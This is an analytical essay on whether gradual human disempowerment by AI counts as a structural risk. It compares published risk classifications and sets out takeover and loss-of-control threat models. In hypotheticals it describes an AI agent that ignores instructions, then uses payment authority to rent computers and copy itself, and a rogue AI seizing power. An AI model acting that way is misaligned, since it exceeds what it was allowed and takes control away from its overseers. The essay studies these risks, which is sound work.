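Suppose AI takes over most paid work while elections still decide who governs and officials still obey the law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted labour displacement as a structural harm. It also passes the one-actor test, since an employer who kept all her staff might lose business to rivals.

These workers lose income, and many lose skills and a sense of purpose. This is structural harm without disempowerment, because the workers have not lost control of their society. They can vote to tax automated companies or limit what those companies do.

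It is less certain that the situation would last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* expects people who lose economic leverage to lose political influence too, as the owners of AI turn their wealth into power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the economy, culture and the state, which start out in good order, would not instead keep one another that way. Voters could use the state to protect their incomes, and secure incomes would help them keep control of it.

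The critique also suggests a way to make this arrangement stable. The government would tax AI, give everyone money to invest, and legally restrict them to spending only the returns. Legislators would then not have to approve a new payment every year. If each adult received $500,000 and earned 5 percent a year after inflation, each would have $25,000 a year to live on.

A government could still confiscate the investments. A reply to the critique explains that this would be more dangerous than it is now because someone who loses their savings but can work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. Displaced workers would all be in the pensioner's position, so one bad government could do them much greater harm.

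The arrangement could last for generations if courts and elections stayed strong. But if they weakened, gradual disempowerment could follow without any new technology, because companies had already stopped needing the society's people.

### What drives replacement and what makes it costly

The six cases differ in whether rivals put pressure on one another and in whether institutions still need people. Either condition can change without the other:

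| | Institutions still need people | Institutions need people much less |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals press one another | Exposed submarines | Automated companies; displaced workers |
| No rivals are necessary | AI companions, at first | World government; the ruler's army |

Competition, which is central to the 2019 article, helps to explain why institutions replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may then lose influence because institutions no longer depend on them. Critch and Krueger had already described part of this lost dependence as a loss of trade leverage.

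The spread of farming shows that competition can leave people worse off even while they are still needed. Assadi explains that farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have chosen the change.

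The rulers of farming societies needed farmers alive to bring in the harvest, which limited how far they could let the farmers' lives deteriorate. A ruler whose machines brought in the harvest would not face that limit, even if competition between societies was no fiercer than before.

A comment below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same point about modern states. Even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and the commenter thinks this is because the governments needed them. That need is a weak protection. China depended on its peasants, yet its famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. Still, a government that needed almost nobody would lack even this reason for restraint.

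People lose influence over an institution when it no longer depends on them and they have no other power over it. The displaced workers keep their influence because they can vote and officials respect the result.

This affects which remedies would work. An agreement between rivals could slow the automation of companies, but it would not stop a world government from replacing its officials to save money. A law that kept humans in the army would preserve some of the public's leverage over the state but would not keep submarines hidden. Assadi's world government could end every race and still leave its citizens with no leverage over it. Assadi acknowledges that attempts to stop competitive pressures could pose serious risks of their own.

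### Is a government without rivals too unrealistic?

The world government case separates the loss of dependence on people from competition more clearly than the other cases do, because such a government has no rivals. A critic could object that no such government exists, and that Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on competition to explain why people would hand over so much to AI. Without that pressure, the critic might argue, a government could automate slowly, notice the danger and stop.

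*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a similar doubt about whether the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control, especially if truthful AI could warn them. The leaders of a world government would have even less reason to take the risk.

This is a good objection to treating the case as a forecast. But the case is meant to test what the concept requires, and an unlikely case can do that as well as a likely one. Salt makes iron rust faster, but iron also rusts in fresh water, so it would be wrong to define rust as damage caused by salt, even if no ship had ever sailed on a lake. Similarly, competition can speed up the loss of human influence without being part of what that loss is.

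A realistic case on a smaller scale is a national tax office, which has no competitor but has reason to automate because software is cheaper than staff. Few people would call this disempowerment while ministers and courts can still overrule the software. But even without competitive pressure, the office comes to rely less on officials who could refuse an unlawful order.

Leaders without rivals could also be short-sighted. In the comments below the critique, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a person who accepts a century of wealth and power on the understanding that AI will take over afterwards. The co-author adds that if many people make such bargains, others will feel pressure to follow. But the bargain could tempt even a leader with no rivals, because later generations would suffer the consequences.

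This does not show that people are as likely to lose influence without competition as with it. *Why do we need social singularity?* borrows a comparison from *War and Technology*, a 2016 book by Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. A government with rivals may feel pressure to adopt a technology, while one without rivals can wait as long as it likes. Its citizens would therefore have more time to object, but they would need to do so while there were still officials and soldiers who could take their side.

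## Refinement, subtype or new category

The question of whether gradual disempowerment is a structural risk can mean several things, and the answer can depend on which is meant. It can be about whether Kulveit and colleagues explained something that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had left unexplained. It can also be about whether every case of disempowerment would pass the one-actor test, or whether some cases fall outside the older idea of structural risk altogether.

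### Three possible relations

A later idea refines an earlier one if it specifies a mechanism that the earlier one left open. In the 1840s people already knew that cholera moved from town to town. The physician John Snow refined this idea by arguing that the disease travelled in drinking water.

A subtype meets every condition of an older category and adds at least one more. A square, for example, is a rectangle with equal sides. If even one case fits the newer category but not the older one, the newer category is not a subtype.

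A new category has members that the older one excludes, although the two may overlap. Many musicians teach, but musicians are not a subtype of teacher, because some have never taught anyone.

Gradual disempowerment is a subtype of structural risk if every case of it is also a case of structural risk, and a new category if even one case is not, so it cannot be both. Either way, it could also be a refinement, because refinement is a relation between explanations rather than between groups of cases.

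About a year after the 2025 paper appeared, Krueger wrote that it both introduced the concept of gradual disempowerment and argued that this could happen and be catastrophic. He admitted that the two were somewhat jumbled together in his own mind and in the wider discussion. The concept can be a subtype or a new category because it picks out a group of cases, while the argument can be a refinement because it explains how those cases would come about.

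### The case for refinement

The best argument that Kulveit and colleagues refined the older idea has three premises:

1. Zwetsloot and Dafoe held that AI can cause harm by changing the conditions in which people make decisions. They mentioned job losses but did not ask what would happen to the influence of people who lost their jobs.
2. Kulveit and colleagues supply an answer. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people who are less useful have less to bargain with.
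3. An account that supplies a missing mechanism refines the account that lacked it.

A critic could reply that the 2025 paper adds to the 2019 article's account without refining it, because the two explain different things. The 2019 article mainly explains why competent, well-meaning people make choices that lead to harm, while the 2025 paper mainly explains why institutions treat people well and why they might stop.

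This objection rests on too narrow a reading of the 2019 article. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask how AI affects the whole structure in which people act, including their incentives. A company's need for staff gives it an incentive to treat them tolerably. If AI removes that need, and with it the incentive, it changes the structure in the sense they meant.

The argument for refinement therefore succeeds, but its conclusion is modest because the structural perspective is so broad that almost any account of how AI changes incentives would refine it. This includes an account of how data centres affect electricity prices.

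### The case for a subtype

Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is one kind of structural risk could argue as follows:

1. A risk is structural if it would stay about as high were one actor to behave differently.
2. Humanity could lose its influence only through the choices of a great many employers, officials, voters and consumers, so none of them could prevent the loss alone.
3. Every case of gradual disempowerment is therefore a structural risk, with the added conditions that AI replaces people and that the loss becomes permanent.

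The second premise is doubtful. The imagined world government that replaces its officials with AI to save money has no rivals, and its cabinet could have prevented the loss by keeping human staff.

A defender of the argument might answer that if the cabinet can still change course, some people still influence the state and humanity has not yet lost control. On this view, disempowerment is complete only when no human can reverse it, and by then every case would pass the one-actor test.

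The test also covers what people could have done earlier, so the defender is wrong to treat a loss that nobody can now reverse as one that nobody could have prevented. Suppose the government could rehire human officials during the first 15 years, but not afterwards, because nobody would remember how to do the work. A minister who changed their mind in year 20 would achieve nothing, but the cabinet's decision in year 1 would still have made the difference.

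Gradual disempowerment is not a subtype of structural risk by definition, at least if a government counts as one actor. The argument that it is a subtype works much better as a claim about likely cases, because no world government exists, and nearly 200 national governments and many millions of employers make their own decisions about AI. A forecaster can reasonably treat gradual disempowerment as a structural risk, but a definition should allow for exceptions.

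### The case for a new category

The exceptions are the basis of the argument that the 2025 paper describes something new:

1. Gradual disempowerment requires institutions to stop needing people and people to lose influence as a result. It does not require rivals.
2. Governments have reasons to adopt AI that do not depend on rivals. Kulveit and colleagues mention that AI can apply policies more consistently than human officials and gives leaders more predictable control.
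3. A single government could therefore cause gradual disempowerment for those reasons alone, and the one-actor test would exclude that case from structural risk.

One objection is that competition is the main cause of disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' own account. They predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Krueger expects competition to make people delegate even to AI they distrust, and compares such systems to the film policeman who breaks every rule but is too good to dismiss. A category distinguished by cases without competition would then be defined by its least likely cases. This is a reason to expect few such cases, but any that occurred would still be disempowerment.

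Tom Davidson's critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests a more serious objection. If every convincing version of the scenario involves either misaligned AI or a few people with most of the power, older categories already cover whatever structural risk does not.

Davidson nevertheless accepts that states could stop serving citizens whose labour they no longer need, but distinguishes this from a coup carried out with AI, calling it an "importantly different route" to concentrated power. Unlike a coup, this route needs no plotters, so a government that guarded only against them would miss it.

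That reply shows that the mechanism is distinctive, but a distinctive mechanism can still belong to an existing category. The argument for a new category therefore establishes that gradual disempowerment can occur without structural risk, as the one-actor test defines it, but not that it can occur outside every existing category.

### What people mean by "structural risk"

The three arguments lead to different conclusions partly because "structural risk" has several meanings:

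| Meaning of "structural risk" | How gradual disempowerment relates to it |
|---|---|
| A perspective on the causes of any risk | Refinement |
| Google DeepMind's category | Subtype, with rare exceptions |
| Racing and strategic instability alone | New category that overlaps with racing |

A perspective has no members, so nothing can be a subtype of it. An analyst can use the structural perspective to study gradual disempowerment, nuclear war or a car crash. The 2025 paper adds to what the analyst would find by directing attention to which institutions still need people, and what they need them for.

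Under Google DeepMind's definition, a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented it, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of one agent, which could be a whole government. This small difference affects how the world government case is classified. If replacing any one member of its cabinet would not have stopped the automation, the harm is structural by DeepMind's definition. An exception is possible but far-fetched, since it would need a single ruler who meant well, could have kept human officials, and eventually lost control to the AI that replaced those officials.

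If "structural AI risk" covers only races and military instability, it excludes many cases of gradual disempowerment. For example, a tax office that automates to save money is not in a race, and neither is a widower who prefers an AI companion to his neighbours. Much of the replacement of people in business would still count as a race, so the two categories would overlap considerably. People who agree on all the facts about gradual disempowerment can therefore disagree about whether it is a new category, because they define structural risk differently.

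### Where existing schemes put it

Published schemes also differ. Critch and Krueger used "multi-multi alignment" for the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people. In a footnote to DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues say that most harms from failing to solve this problem would be primarily structural. That general rule would cover most cases of gradual disempowerment.

The plan defines misalignment narrowly, as cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Under that definition, an economy run by obedient AI systems could drift away from what people want without any of them being misaligned. This could happen without anyone misusing the systems, and the harm would not come from a short series of mistaken outputs. Of the plan's four areas, only structural risk would cover this case.

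*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* separates "gradual loss of control", based on the scenario in the 2025 paper, from "geopolitical risk", in which a race between countries leads to war. It describes both as non-linear, meaning that they arise through feedback and interaction instead of a simple chain of cause and effect. It also notes that people often call non-linear risks structural, so in effect it treats disempowerment and racing as two kinds of structural risk.

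The paper also classifies gradual loss of control as a first-order effect of AI and war as a second-order effect, meaning a consequence of a consequence. This is questionable because its own example of a second-order effect is political instability that follows mass unemployment, and Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe people losing political influence partly because they have already lost their economic role.

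The description of gradual loss of control also combines two ideas. It begins with Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, in which harms accumulate before a final trigger, but the flowchart follows Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which does not require a trigger.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk that accumulates slowly. Other risks in this group include mass unemployment, the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, the permanent entrenchment of today's values, and enfeeblement through overdependence on AI. The paper classifies race dynamics separately, as a "risk amplifier" that makes misuse, misalignment and systemic risks more likely.

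This arrangement is close to what Clarke and Whittlestone recommended, because it treats competitive pressure as something that can worsen any risk. It also avoids the common mistake of confusing what makes a risk more likely with what type of risk it is. Racing can make disempowerment more likely, as drought does with forest fires, but disempowerment is not a type of racing.

Bengio and colleagues list effects on jobs and human autonomy under "systemic risks" but loss of control under "malfunctions". They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A fully automated economy could meet that definition even if every system in it worked as designed, so the heading "malfunctions" would be misleading for such a case.

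The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has given gradual disempowerment its own problem profile because humanity could lose control even if engineers prevented AI systems from seeking power. The profile reports disagreement about how the problem relates to AI alignment and says it is hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI. A separate profile helps people choose what to work on, but it does not imply that the two risks have separate causes.

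These schemes are weak evidence about what gradual disempowerment is, because their writers had different purposes. But none of the schemes treats gradual disempowerment as merely a race.

### A spectrum with rogue AI

The boundary with misalignment is also blurred. Krueger places gradual disempowerment and rogue AI on a two-dimensional spectrum, based on how quickly AI gains power and who brings that about. In a typical rogue AI scenario, an AI system suddenly seizes power, whereas in gradual disempowerment people slowly hand it over. Krueger thinks many scenarios lie between these two, including handovers that happen partly through recklessness or negligence.

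For example, suppose a bank let an AI agent approve payments even though the agent had ignored instructions during testing, and the agent then used that authority to rent computers and run copies of itself. The agent would have some power that the bank gave it and some that it took for itself.

Krueger also thinks that gradual disempowerment is compatible with a full rogue AI scenario. In one of the outcomes he considers most likely, competition drives people to hand over control and, at the same time, to race recklessly toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They ignore the warning signs, and a rogue AI eventually emerges.

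Disempowerment could make a dangerous AI harder to stop. If an electricity company had dismissed every engineer who could run the grid by hand, switching off its AI would cause a blackout. The company's managers might hesitate to switch it off even with clear evidence that it was dangerous.

The overlap matters when estimating the total risk. Suppose a forecaster gives rogue AI and gradual disempowerment a 10 percent chance each, including a 6 percent chance that both happen. The chance of at least one is then 14 percent, and adding the two figures would overstate it as 20 percent.

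The categories at the ends of a spectrum can still be useful, as "day" and "night" are. Krueger's spectrum also does not determine whether gradual disempowerment is a structural risk, because competition can push people toward either end.

### Google DeepMind's decision about scope

DeepMind's plan illustrates how classifying a risk can affect who works on it. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out, partly because an AI developer is poorly placed to create new norms and institutions. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's public summary of the plan, mentions structural risks only when listing the four risk areas, but it describes a coordinated international approach to governance as critical.

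That reason applies well to much of gradual disempowerment. A company cannot decide how many human soldiers a country should have or when it should hold elections. But a developer can do some useful things more easily than a government, such as finding out how often customers let its models make decisions without human approval and publishing the figures. Kulveit and colleagues ask for this sort of evidence, including better monitoring of how AI systems influence their users.

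Technical research can also give governments more options. Shah and colleagues point out that if engineers learn to align a model with any target, regulators can hold models to standards that are hard to state precisely. For example, a law might require a government's AI advisers to explain each bill in terms an ordinary voter could understand. Such a law would achieve little if nobody knew how to train a model to comply.

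People disagree about how much technical success would help. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one person argues that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows what to do even if they succeed. Another replies that "corrigibility" would solve exactly this kind of problem. The term has several meanings, but roughly, a corrigible AI system is one that lets people correct it.

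Corrigible AI would remove one obstacle to recovery, since it would not resist a government that wanted to reverse a decision. But the government might not want to. A finance minister who saved billions by automating the tax office might be glad that she could reverse the change at any time, and still never do so. Citizens who objected would still need some way to force her to reverse it.

The choice of label can also affect who enters the field. Duvenaud, another co-author of the 2025 paper, has compared gradual disempowerment with a "treacherous turn", in which AI cooperates until it is strong enough to betray people. He thinks the two may need somewhat different skills, and that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". 80,000 Hours recommends further research and suggests that people trained in history, economics, philosophy, sociology or political science may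 be especially useful. An organisation that treated the problem only as a branch of AI alignment might not think to hire them.

### The 2025 responses and the 2019 agreements

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted countries and companies to agree on a definition of the problem, draw lines, monitor them and punish anyone who crossed them. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response, about half of which fit that pattern:

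| Response | Examples | Counterpart in the 2019 article |
|---|---|---|
| Measure people's influence | Track how much popular media people still create, and how complex laws have become | Defining the problem and monitoring |
| Limit AI's influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions; restrict AI ownership of assets | Drawing lines and enforcing them |
| Strengthen people's influence | Make democratic processes faster and more representative; develop AI delegates | Only the general call for better institutions |
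| Align whole systems | Study how people, institutions and AI can together keep serving human values | None |

Measurement is the least controversial of these, but it is difficult. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Length alone would be an unreliable guide, because a long law may be clear and a short one may give an AI system unlimited discretion. The researchers also want to know how AI takes part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying, which turns money into political influence.

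Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it. Suppose an insurer can employ a claims assessor for $60,000 a year or use an AI system for $20,000. A yearly fine of $45,000 for each automated job would deter the insurer, because automating the job would save only $40,000. If the AI system's price fell to $5,000, the insurer would save $55,000 and would still gain $10,000 after paying the fine. Legislators would have to keep raising the fine as AI became cheaper.

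Strengthening people's influence would help them insist on such changes. Proposals for doing this include tools for forecasting a policy's effects and for helping large groups bargain. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that making institutions easier to influence is not enough, since AI could also shape what voters want.

"Ecosystem alignment" is the last, most ambitious and least developed of the paper's proposals. "Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that nobody has a compelling vision of how very capable AI could become part of society while people kept meaningful influence. Without such a vision, it is hard to say what a well-aligned system would look like, let alone how to build it.

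### Would ending the race be enough?

An agreement that ended racing would reduce the pressure to replace people, but its effect on disempowerment would depend on what it prohibited.

If labs agreed to develop AI more slowly, people would have more time. Suppose AI takes over 5 percent of a government's original posts each year, and citizens lose their influence over the government once AI has taken over 80 percent of those posts. This would happen after 16 years. At half the pace it would happen after 32 years, unless citizens used the extra time to secure their influence in some other way.

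If labs agreed instead on strict safety standards, they might speed up the replacement of people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators must approve their products and courts can hold them liable. A similar system for AI would prevent many accidents. But an AI tax inspector that made fewer errors than a human one and never broke the law would meet the standards, and the government would have a better reason to dismiss its human inspectors.

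An agreement to keep people in certain roles, such as judge and soldier, would address disempowerment more directly but be harder to reach than an agreement to stop racing. In the two-lab example, each lab does better if both are careful than if both are fast, so both would welcome rules they could enforce on each other. Two governments that want to automate their tax offices have no such common interest. Neither suffers when the other does it, and the leaders of both might prefer officials who never refuse an order.

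Armies are different, because a government that kept human soldiers might fear a neighbour with faster automated ones. An agreement between rivals could remove this obstacle to keeping human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues also say that the success of other limits on AI will depend on international coordination. The agreement Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended, or one like it, is therefore likely to be necessary, even though governments would still have their own reasons for replacing people.

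The pressure to keep people in government would have to come mainly from citizens, and an agreement to slow AI development would give them more time to apply it.
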